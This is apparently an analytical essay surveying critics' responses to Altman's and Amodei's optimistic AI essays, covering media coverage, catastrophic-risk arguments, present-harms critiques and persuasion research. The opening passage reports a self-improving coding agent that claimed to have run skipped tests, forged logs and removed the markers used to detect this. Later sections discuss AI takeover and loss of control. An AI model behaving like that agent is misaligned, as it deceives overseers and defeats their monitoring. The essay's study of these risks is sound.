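Kahn reported that some people on social media had accused Altman of "shameless hype" over *The Gentle Singularity*, then looked for research that might support Altman's claims. He found the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with the computer scientist Jeff Clune. The researchers gave the program a set of coding problems, had it analyze its results and propose one change to itself, and tested the new version. They kept every version that still worked, even those that scored lower, so that later versions could build on any of them. After 80 generations, its score had risen from 20% to 50% on one common coding test and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another.

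This is evidence for what Altman called a "larval" form of self-improvement, but it does not support him as strongly as Kahn's headline suggested. The program improved the code around a language model without changing the model itself, as Kahn implies when he notes that the improvements still worked after the researchers swapped in a different model. A takeoff would need the models to improve as well.

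Kahn also described a problem that Altman hadn't mentioned. The program sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had skipped, and it forged the logs. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it often improved, but sometimes it removed the markers they used to catch it. Kahn concluded that Altman might be right about the event horizon, but that nobody yet knew whether the singularity would be gentle. Kahn's article omits Altman's own warning but gives a better example of misalignment than Altman did. Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (July 2026) set the same sort of claim against a much worse example of misalignment, the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

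*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from *Faster, Please!*, takes the essay seriously. It suggests that Altman was responding to Amodei's warnings about unemployment and to a Pew survey in which 17% of Americans and 56% of experts had a positive view of AI. The writer liked the vision but doubted its timeline, because he saw no sign of such rapid change in economic data, companies' use of AI or financial markets.

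Fast Company thought Amodei worth hearing because Anthropic had spent time and money on safeguards, and because he was more specific than either AI's doomsayers or its showmen. EDRM also praised him for being specific, and contrasted him with Altman. Amodei does give more detail, which makes his forecasts easier to check but no more likely to come true, and neither reviewer did much checking.

### Whose claims fill the news

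Journalists questioned Amodei's need for money more closely than his claims about biology. Quartz, Sherwood News and Fast Company repeated his medical predictions, but none quoted a biologist or doctor from outside Anthropic. Sherwood News did object that he treated processing power as "the missing ingredient in all of human history", but it overlooked the five limits on intelligence that Amodei lists.

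Earlier research suggests that this reliance on companies predates the essays. In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford analysed 760 articles about AI, published over eight months by six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study covers one country and was done before ChatGPT, so we can't use it to estimate how often companies determine what the news covers now.

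Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a similar complaint about news of AI's dangers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect argues that journalists assume the people who build the technology know best, and either ignore outside critics or treat them as a separate group of sceptics. It relies on a few striking cases rather than a count, and one of them, Hinton, had left Google three years earlier so that he could speak more freely. But the complaint fits much of the coverage of the hopeful essays.

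Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gave Axios his 38-page essay on AI's dangers before he published it. To explain why the warning mattered, Axios told its readers that Anthropic's newest model and coding tools were "the talk of Silicon Valley and America's C-suites", and that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind the company's products. An executive looking for AI software could have read the warning as a recommendation of Anthropic's products.

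## Objections from people who work on catastrophic risk

People who work on catastrophic risk were more interested in how anyone would keep control of the AI that delivers the benefits, while many reporters asked what the essays would do for the companies' finances. The risk researchers worry that an AI able to cure most diseases might also be able to kill everyone. They seldom dismiss the promised cures as hype, because many of them expect AI to become at least as powerful as Altman and Amodei say.

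### Assuming that alignment is solved

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, summarized Altman's plan in *The Gentle Singularity* as solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap and widespread, and then muddling through. His main objection is that the essay gives readers no reason to expect the good future it describes. He argues that this future depends on aligning machines that are smarter than people, that nobody yet knows how to do that, and that Altman doesn't say how anyone might find out.

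Altman accepts the first premise, since he puts alignment first, and he doesn't challenge the second in the essay. Mowshowitz adds that the plan would have problems even if alignment succeeded. Altman wants AI to act on what people collectively want and also to give each user a lot of freedom, but it can't do both when a user asks for something most people would oppose. Altman leaves society to set the limits, and Mowshowitz asks what "society" means once its most capable agents are machines.

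Mowshowitz also doubts Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He accepts that they can adapt to new jobs, but gives decapitation as an example of something they can't adapt to. His other example is chess. After computers overtook the best players, a human with a computer could still beat a computer alone for a while, but eventually the human stopped adding anything. Mowshowitz expects the same in other kinds of work, so he sees little point in Altman's idea that people will gradually merge with machines.

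Most of these objections concern what Altman leaves out, but the forecaster Eli Lifland objected to his example of social media feeds as misaligned AI. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reports, Lifland said he worried less about AI that serves only short-term goals than about developers being unable to give a superintelligence any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI safety, thought Altman's description was right. Developers must be able to make an AI pursue some goal before they can make it pursue people's long-term wishes, so reaching Altman's target would require solving Lifland's problem. But Ladish thought Altman was "wildly optimistic" about reaching that target. Lifland answered that the example still gave the wrong impression.

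Ladish is right about the definition, but Lifland correctly predicts what a newcomer would learn from it. Feeds do roughly what the companies running them want. As Mowshowitz points out, everyone knows how to make them serve users better and why companies don't. A reader who generalizes from feeds will conclude that alignment requires better-behaved companies, but Lifland fears a problem that even the best-behaved company couldn't solve.

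The best reply to Mowshowitz's main objection is that a writer may describe a good outcome without showing that it is likely, just as a surgeon may tell a patient what life will be like after a successful operation. Amodei does this openly in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader called this approach coherent. Another said that the essay assumes alignment has been solved by a method cheap enough for nearly every developer to adopt.

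The reply works less well for Altman, because he makes a forecast about the actual world: takeoff has started, and living through it will probably feel manageable. The reply also doesn't cover everything Amodei assumes. The AI he describes becomes somewhat smarter than the best humans and then seems to stay at about that level for five to ten years. One LessWrong reader saw no reason progress would stop there, and thought Amodei should say so if he expected people to slow it down on purpose.

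Amodei hints at an answer in a footnote, where he says the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb. But few readers would gather from this that, as a comment on the essay put it, he might be describing a world that had made a massive effort to slow AI down. This is a better criticism than the one about alignment, because Amodei tells readers he is assuming alignment.

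Most of Amodei's essay is description, so he doesn't need to give odds of success. But the entente strategy, his plan for democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI, is advice, and he can't recommend it by assuming that it will succeed, just as a surgeon who recommends an operation has to tell the patient the odds.

### A race that nobody can win

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attacked that advice within weeks. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he argued as follows:

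1. If democracies hurry to build powerful AI, China will almost certainly do the same.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
3. Developers are closer to building AI at human level than to controlling it.
4. Whoever finishes first will therefore probably lose control of it, and everyone will lose.

He calls this a suicide race because both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

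The argument depends on the third premise. Tegmark expected the first human-level AI to be a language model connected to memory, programming tools and other software, and he thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. A reader, Noosphere89, proposed training an AI on large collections of examples of human values before it became clever enough to fool the people judging it. Tegmark replied that the plan contained no proofs or even numerical limits on the risk. He wants guarantees like those for jet engines, which regulators expect to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failure per hour. Noosphere89 thought that several imperfect safeguards together might be enough. Another reader doubted that anyone could measure an AI's reliability the way engineers measure an engine's.

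Tegmark proposes instead that each country allow only "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Companies would have to prove that their systems met this standard. He expects governments to adopt such rules without a treaty, because neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a machine to overthrow it. The two governments would then share a reason to impose the rules on everyone else.

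A reader named Gordon objected that most people understand a tool as something that doesn't act on its own, while Tegmark's definition includes any AI that someone can control. He wrote that the proposal then amounts to "build AI safely", without enough detail to act on. This is close to Mowshowitz's complaint about Altman, but Tegmark does say that nobody should build the machine if nobody can meet the standard.

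Amodei and Tegmark agree that people could lose control of AI, but they disagree about which way of avoiding this is realistic. Amodei thinks a lead over rivals can help make AI safe by giving developers time for interpretability research. Tegmark disagrees because he considers it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the control problem in time if companies simply keep scaling. He thinks it is possible to get rivals to stop. Amodei rejected that idea in January 2026, arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on.

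Several replies to *The Hopium Wars* challenged Tegmark on whether rivals would stop. One argued that a government might accept some risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was a rival taking over. The government could also impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building a stronger system for its army. To stop, each side would need either a way to check on the other or a firm belief that the AI was uncontrollable. The argument began because people disagreed about whether it could be controlled.

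Another reply was that the right American policy depends on how likely AI is to take over, how bad a Chinese victory would be, and whether China would stop if America did. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an AI takeover scores 0, a controlled Chinese AI 20, a controlled American one 100, and a world where neither country builds it 80. Suppose also that the risk of takeover is 50% if both race, with equal chances of finishing first, and 30% if China continues alone. Racing is then worth 30 on average, and holding back while China continues is worth 14. On these numbers, America should race if it is certain that China won't stop, but hold back if there is more than about a one in four chance that China would stop too.

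If Tegmark is right that the risk of takeover is 95% whether one country races or both do, racing is worth 3 and holding back while China continues is worth 1. Racing is still the better choice if China is certain to continue, but a chance of about 1 in 40 that China would stop is enough to make holding back better. Tegmark therefore doesn't need to show that China would probably cooperate if he is right about control, but he needs much better evidence about China if he is wrong.

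It is harder for Tegmark to answer the objection that some national leaders might want powerful AI only to study it in a sealed laboratory, so that they know how worried to be about other countries' versions. The more dangerous he makes it sound, the more they might spend to get it first, unless he also persuades them that it would escape. A reader called Nathan raised the problem of enforcement. He expected the cost of building dangerous AI to keep falling until a home computer was enough, and by then a ban would require governments to watch everyone's computers.

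Noosphere89 thought the real disagreement was about which disaster to fear most, and guessed that Amodei considers permanent dictatorship more likely than extinction. Another reader pointed out that people can use AI to rule forever only if they can control it. If controlled AI would lead to dictatorship 80% of the time, but the chance of controlling it is only 10%, then the chance of dictatorship by that route is 8%. Two people who agree on the 80% can still fear different disasters because they disagree about control. Tegmark answered that even someone who fears dictatorship far more than extinction shouldn't build a machine that nobody can control.

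People who work on catastrophic risk don't all agree with Tegmark. He later wrote that the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks superintelligence is inevitable. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a writer on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, concluded "with dismay" that most of their movement belonged to that camp. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that Amodei's doubts about stopping are common among people who don't run AI companies.

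### Whether calm language makes people less ready

Another objection is to Altman's use of the word "gentle." Readers who expect a gentle change will probably prepare less, yet if takeoff has begun, as he says, there may be little time left to prepare. People may rely on "gentle" as a prediction, so Altman ought to support it.

Mowshowitz finds little support in Altman's essay for the claim that the singularity will be gentle. Altman writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people probably did the same in 10,000 BCE, so Altman is promising little more than that people will be alive. Altman also observes that life has been less strange so far than one might expect this close to superintelligence. But superintelligence would change the world mostly after it is built, so a quiet 2025 is equally consistent with a gentle singularity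 and a violent one.

Altman ends by hoping that humanity will pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Mowshowitz read this, and much of the rest, as telling people that there is nothing to worry about and no need to regulate Altman. The claim about regulation goes beyond the text, since Altman asks society to decide on broad limits. Mowshowitz also quotes Daniel Faggella, who expects the singularity to be violent enough to rip people's skin off, a prediction that needs as much support as Altman's. Faggella doesn't blame Altman for saying otherwise, because Altman's incentives make it hard to say this.

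The weakest premise is that readers became less willing to act. It may well be true, but Mowshowitz offers no evidence for it. Alarm can also stop people from acting if it leaves them with nothing to do. Amodei made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling and warning that demands for extreme action lead to a backlash. Mowshowitz blamed the backlash mainly on powerful economic interests, though he admitted that his own side had made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He added that people who are too restrained eventually go unheard.

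That reply defends hope that comes with a plan, which isn't quite what Altman offers. The political writer Matt Yglesias wished that Altman and others would name the new policies that a much richer world could consider. Mowshowitz thought they had a strong excuse for not doing so, because some of these choices will force people to trade away things they hold sacred, and anyone who raises such a choice before it is unavoidable will be attacked. This excuse explains Altman's silence about a new social contract better than his silence about how to align a superintelligence.

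### What they welcomed, and what they said in 2026

Many of these critics were glad the essays existed. Both Lifland and Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his. *AI 86 Just Think of the Potential* (Mowshowitz, 2024) called *Machines of Loving Grace* "a mostly good essay" about what people could do with powerful AI if they had already solved alignment. Eight months later, Mowshowitz wrote that both Amodei and Altman spent most of their time waving away the important concerns, though he still thought some people needed to hear how good the future could be.

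On LessWrong, one reader of Amodei's essay called positive stories about AI "a seriously undersupplied public good". An Anthropic employee found that the essay helped make their expectations more concrete. They had believed that many wonderful technologies were physically possible, but had no clear picture of how people would get there. They hoped others would publish competing forecasts. The employee is hardly a neutral reviewer, but they described a specific benefit that an essay about danger wouldn't have provided.

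A critic in the same discussion thought Amodei was being selective about what he shared, and reported that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's own. Someone replied that Amodei had signed the 2023 extinction statement and had raised existential risk in written testimony to Congress. So he hadn't hidden his view, but far fewer people would read those documents than an essay about curing cancer. The critic also mocked the idea that Amodei would soon publish an equally thorough and readable account of the dangers, but Amodei published one fifteen months later.

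Critics objected to the entente strategy in Amodei's 2024 essay, but otherwise faulted the essay mostly for what it left out. They objected more to what he wrote in his 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, especially what he wrote about the critics themselves. Mowshowitz thought it had a lot to offer newcomers, and it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. But Amodei had written that the classic argument for doom assumes an AI obsessed with one narrow goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop that argument, replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. He said a superintelligence with a hundred goals is as dangerous as one whose only goal is to make paperclips, and that using a single goal just makes the argument easier to explain. He is right that Amodei misdescribed the argument. But it still matters what the goals are, and Amodei's claim that models pick up humanlike personalities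 is partly about that.

Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said it should act as if the situation might be very dangerous unless it had enough evidence that it wasn't. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The change is real, but the later sentence is about rules for the whole industry, and a company can consistently be more cautious than it asks the law to be. Stewart's other complaint is harder to answer. Amodei expects superhuman AI within a few years, yet he favours learning to align it by trial and error, which takes time and requires people to survive the errors.

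## Objections from critics of AI's present harms

Altman, Amodei and Tegmark all expect AI to become powerful enough to transform the world. Critics of AI's present harms mostly doubt this, and they start from what AI already does to people. *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by the linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna, describes how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. A search of 49 million photos had matched his driving licence to footage of someone else's theft. The detectives admitted the mistake only when Williams held the printed picture next to his face. Three years later, another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant.

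Bender and Hanna contrast these arrests with a forum that Senator Chuck Schumer held in late 2023. He opened it by asking his guests for their p(doom), the probability they gave to AI killing everyone, and their p(hope). Their p(doom) answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of imaginary machines and too distracted to notice real harms. Their example is weakened by the fact that this was the forum in Schumer's series devoted to doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections and privacy.

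### Promise and doom as one sales pitch

Bender and Hanna argue that AI hype comes in a rosy version and a frightening one, and that both help sell the product by making it seem immensely powerful. In an interview with KQED, they described AI's boosters and doomers as flip sides of the same coin. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, had already coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims and turns them into warnings. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, an episode with Vinsel as guest, applied the idea to talk of AI doom.

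In a single sentence near the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he thinks most people underestimate both "how radical the upside of AI could be" and how bad the risks could be. Readers who believe either claim will conclude that AI is more important than they had realized.

A claim can help sales and still be true, so Bender and Hanna need separate evidence that AI is much weaker than its makers say. They argue in part that "AI" is a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, from sorting photos to setting bail. When companies give them all one name, success in one makes people trust the others.

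Bender and Hanna approve of some uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look, because these tools have a limited task and somebody has tested them. They object when companies offer a chatbot to people who can't afford a doctor, a lawyer or a good school. Their objection is a good reason to be careful about promises like those in *The Intelligence Age*, where Altman moves from chatbots to virtual tutors and assistants that coordinate medical care. Altman doesn't say whether his tutors would add to what poor children get now or replace some of it.

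The argument in Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* that AI is weak has become outdated faster than the rest of the book. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, objects that their description would have been accurate for the AI of 2020 and that they admit to not using the technology. According to Eye magazine, the book went to press in late 2024. But the Detroit arrests remain relevant however capable the newest chatbot is, because police trusted an unreliable machine and could make the same mistake with a better one that still errs occasionally.

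Bender and Hanna concede that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing. Their concern is that the marketing works, so evidence that Amodei or Altman is sincere doesn't refute their argument.

Ben Grosser made a similar point with his blacked-out copy of *The Intelligence Age*, a printout dated three days after Altman published it. The words Grosser left visible are mainly about growth, such as "accelerated", "dramatically more" and "better with scale". He also kept Altman's admission that there will be downsides. Altman then wrote that people should maximize AI's benefits while minimizing its harms, but Grosser cut that sentence off after "maximize AI's", so the next visible word is "more". He also kept "mostly a tool for rich people" but removed the condition that this would happen if there were too few chips. The copy shows how much of Altman's vocabulary is about quantity, but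 because Grosser chose which words to keep, it can't show what the essay says as a whole.

Vinsel's complaint also applies to critics. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 piece in which he criticizes progressive academics who condemn technology's harms but study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet. A critic who spends a year refuting Altman's predictions about superintelligence has let Altman choose the subject. Bender and Hanna partly avoid this by writing about people like Williams.

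### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, attribute the promises made about AI more to ideology than to the desire to sell it. In a 2024 paper, they trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism and longtermism matter most for the essays. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people, for example by making their lives much longer. Longtermists think improving the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do now.

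Longtermism could lead someone to neglect living people. Suppose a trillion people might live in the future, and a project raises the chance that they will by one in a million. The project's expected benefit is then a million lives. Someone who accepts this calculation could think the project more important than preventing a hundred thousand deaths today, even though the project will almost certainly make no difference.

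DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its page about the paper, that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's boosters and doomers share these roots.

*Machines of Loving Grace* supports part of this account. Amodei looks forward to doubling the human lifespan and to drugs that improve ordinary people's mood and concentration. He also expects embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease, and thinks it could probably prevent most mental illness. He admits screening for complex traits will be controversial, but guesses that most people would support it for severe conditions. Readers who know the history of eugenics may find this alarming. An important difference is that Amodei wants individuals to choose for themselves,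 while the eugenicists wanted the state to decide who should have children. He doesn't discuss how many private choices could still leave disabled people with less support.

None of the six essays argues that people in the far future matter more than people alive today, so the charge of sacrificing living people to a distant future fits the essays badly. Altman mentions a space colony, but Amodei deliberately leaves out space travel and promises cures within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, many of them for people who are already ill.

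The critics' objection is stronger over a shorter timescale, as with AI's effect on the climate. Altman calls for a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week and promises that AI will help fix the climate. Bender and Hanna, in a passage quoted by Eye magazine, write that people worried about humanity's future should be pushing governments to decarbonise, but are instead racing to build models that use more and more energy. The emissions come before any climate benefit, which may never come. Amodei answers that AI research could make clean energy and carbon removal much cheaper. That is possible, but he doesn't estimate when the climate benefit would outweigh AI's own emissions.

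In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label "TESCREAL" is informative, describing it as covering a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. Some well-known thinkers do hold several of these beliefs. But Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence and Altman wants to build it, so we can't use a label that covers both to predict what someone will do. Whether an idea is true also doesn't depend on its history, just as a malaria vaccine would save as many children if its inventor had got the idea from a transhumanist.

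According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres also argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that nobody can build a safe system if its uses are undefined. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. Engineers can test a bridge because they know roughly what will cross it. Amodei's powerful AI is supposed to do anything a remote worker can do, so nobody could write a complete list of tests. Developers can test for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but they have to think of each danger first. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Suleyman and Tegmark recommend something close to this, which is surprising in Tegmark's case because he is one of the people most worried about extinction.

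### Benefits for everyone, power for a few

The AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry, is more interested in who controls AI. In its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, it argues that the public can't hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of its largest firms. A short notice about the report from the Social Science Research Council, also titled *Artificial Power*, gives the report's central idea, that AI isn't just used by us but also "used on us".

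The report's first chapter, AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), argues that companies use the promise of AGI to end arguments. They say that AGI is close and that if one of them doesn't build it, another will, which gives the project "a veneer of inevitability". A section of that chapter, *The AGI Mythology*, adds that governments then have an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects their citizens. It says that the United States under both Biden and Trump went further and helped American firms race ahead.

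Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI's basic development "seems inevitable", driven by market forces. He could be right, since competition makes it hard for any one company to stop. But the executives who call AI development inevitable also lead companies that are developing it, and governments have restricted profitable technologies before.

Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI for years, compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that they take other people's writing, art and labour, and justify this by saying that everyone will benefit. She reports on workers in Kenya who read violent and sexual material so that OpenAI could filter it, and on people in Chile who opposed a data centre because of the water it would use. Bishop's *AI will kill us/save us* reviews Hao's book and *The AI Con* as accounts of hype and harm in a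 "new economic order".

Amodei is a good test of these arguments because he worries about poor countries more than Altman or Zuckerberg does. He writes that some benefits could spread with little help, as mobile phones did when they reached most of sub-Saharan Africa through markets, without philanthropy. Medical advances can also make distribution easier. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine would need far less organization than treating people each time they fall ill.

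The phones are evidence against the idea that only the rich gain from new technology, but AI Now and Hao are concerned with power. A farmer can profit from knowing the market price of maize while the phone company's owners live abroad and decide what the service costs. If people come to depend on AI for medicine, schooling and work, the companies that run it could raise prices or withdraw the service, and users would have little say.

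Amodei pays less attention to who decides. His hopes for growth in poor countries rest partly on "AI finance ministers and central bankers". He writes that an important question is "how to get developing world governments to adopt them" while respecting self-determination, and he expects some of these governments to be sceptical. He thus treats their doubts mainly as an obstacle to adoption. Yet a finance ministry would have good reasons to hesitate before relying on a foreign company's system for economic policy, especially if that company's government might cut off access.

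Amodei's malaria proposals raise the same problem. Scientists could release mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population and could wipe it out. Amodei likes this option because it takes only one or a few centralized actions, while a medical campaign has to treat millions of people. But no individual can opt out of a gene drive, and the mosquitoes would cross borders. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them young children, so the case for using a gene drive may still be overwhelming, but the people who live in the affected areas should make that decision.

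When Amodei worries about people opting out, he mainly means those who harm themselves by refusing a helpful technology. He expects most of them to accept it eventually, because movements against technology have had "more bark than bite". This concern leaves out the people AI Now is most concerned about, such as Robert Williams, who never chose facial recognition and had no way to refuse it.

Williams needed a collective decision, either a law or a city policy. Amodei mentions such decisions too, but his example is nuclear power, which he thinks regulation and misplaced fear have held back. He may be right about that, but if collective refusal appears only as a mistake, readers won't learn that a town might reasonably vote against facial recognition or a data centre.

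His better answer to these critics is in the section on government, where he says that worries about discrimination by AI in the courts are important. He also proposes an AI that would help people claim every benefit the law entitles them to. That would give ordinary people more power against an institution, provided that they controlled the AI rather than the institution.

### How fast cures and growth could spread

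Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may eventually change the world a great deal, but argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this will probably take decades, as it did with electricity. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the much slower process of organizations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories and retrained their workers.

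This objection casts more doubt on Amodei's timetable than on his list of cures. He cites the eradication of smallpox to support his hope that many of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within a decade. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case was in 1977. The World Health Organization's intensified campaign took only about ten years, though, so progress can be fast once governments decide to pay for it. His other example, polio, is less encouraging, because the disease persists despite a vaccine that has existed since 1955 and a global campaign that began in 1988.

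The COVID vaccines are a harder case for him. Regulators approved them quickly, as he points out, but at the end of 2021, a year after the first approvals, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and a lack of scientific talent was not the main obstacle.

Amodei anticipated some of this by including human constraints among his five limits on intelligence. But he thinks medicine is unusual because people generally use a drug once it exists. He also expects AI to get around many obstacles eventually. That is more plausible for work AI can do alone, such as writing software or choosing experiments, than for anything that requires a ministry to approve a budget or a nurse to reach a village.

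Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified what they disagree with. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay, and explained that "normal" didn't mean unimportant or predictable. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI development speeds up until people lose control. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with Lifland and others who had worked on the scenario. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built soon.

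Amodei measures his timeline from the arrival of powerful AI, so part of his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about whether such a system will exist soon. The rest is about how quickly institutions would change if it did. On that question, the history of vaccines supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than Amodei.

Slow diffusion would delay some dangers less than it delays benefits. A hospital has to buy an AI system, test it and train its staff before patients gain anything, while a person who wants to make a weapon needs only the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that society can strengthen its defences at other points, such as the companies that supply dangerous materials. That is sensible, but it depends on persuading institutions to change, which they themselves expect to be slow.

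### Testing the claim about distraction

Critics of AI's present harms often say that talk of extinction takes attention away from people like Williams and Woodruff. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about harms it causes now, such as bias, or about its possible benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about different dangers.

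People who had just read about catastrophe became more worried about it but remained just as worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. If the distraction claim were right, their concern about these present harms should have fallen. With so many participants, a large drop would probably have shown up. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the result but criticizes Emma Hoes for calling extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. The post notes that her wording, if anything, suggests a bias in the other direction. Researchers with little sympathy for talk of doom had good reason to look for distraction, so their finding none is more credible.

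Of the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study, those about AI's benefits most resemble the abundance essays. But the study's two main findings are about warnings, so they don't show whether promises of cures make people forget present harms. Reading a few hopeful headlines is also very different from reading 14,000 words by a company head whom the reader may already admire.

In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says, carefully, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Such discussion could still draw attention away from present problems in places the experiments didn't examine. Survey respondents can be very worried about every risk at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have time for only so many hearings. If a committee holds ten hearings a year and gives six to extinction,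 four remain for everything else, even if every member cares as much about false arrests as before.

The experiments also left out part of what critics complain about. Hoes and Gilardi had people read a few headlines once and then asked all of them about present harms. Someone who reads only about extinction for a year gets no such reminder of those harms. The experiments also couldn't test whether warnings of doom crowd out other news or affect lobbying. To test the first, researchers would have to count what newspapers publish over time. To test the second, they would have to track who met legislators, what those people asked for and which bills moved forward.

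At least in the short term, the result counts against Bender and Hanna's claim that p(doom) leaves the public too distracted to see daily harms. It is much weaker evidence against AI Now's claim that the promise of AGI gives governments a reason not to act, because a government could use that excuse even if every voter were worried about present harms.

There is also some evidence that warnings about extinction don't hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organizations that want the public to take AI's risks more seriously, argue that such warnings haven't produced lasting public pressure, perhaps because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. More concern doesn't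 guarantee action, and the researchers are campaigners looking for messages that work. But if they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about the harms that Bender, Hanna and Gebru describe.

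## Experiments and surveys on whether interested sources are believed

Hoes and Gilardi changed what people read about AI and measured the effect on their worries. The abundance essays also have famous authors, and many readers know that these authors run companies that stand to gain. Psychologists have studied how much such knowledge affects what people believe since the mid-twentieth century. Most of their experiments were about ordinary subjects such as river pollution and used cars.

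### Two ways to distrust a speaker

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. Participants read a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always argued for protecting the river. The researchers told some participants that he had previously worked with either industrial or environmental interests, and told others that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

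Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes two biases that listeners may suspect in a speaker: a knowledge bias, where his view of the facts is skewed, and a reporting bias, where he knows the facts but won't state them to the audience he is addressing. Participants judged an environmental lawyer sincere but found him less persuasive than an industrial lawyer who took the same position. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere and again found him unpersuasive.

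The same reasoning explains both results. A listener who can explain a statement by the speaker's background or audience doesn't need to suppose that it's true. But if the speaker's background and audience should have pushed him to say the opposite, the best remaining explanation is that the statement is true.

The head of an AI company invites both suspicions. He works among people who build AI and hears about its successes every day, so he could honestly overestimate it. He also has investors, and might keep quiet about anything that would alarm them. People who defend the essays against the charge of hype usually say that the writers are sincere, as McKay did when he described Altman's post as conviction. Sincerity rules out only the reporting bias, and participants discounted the environmental lawyer even though they believed he was sincere.

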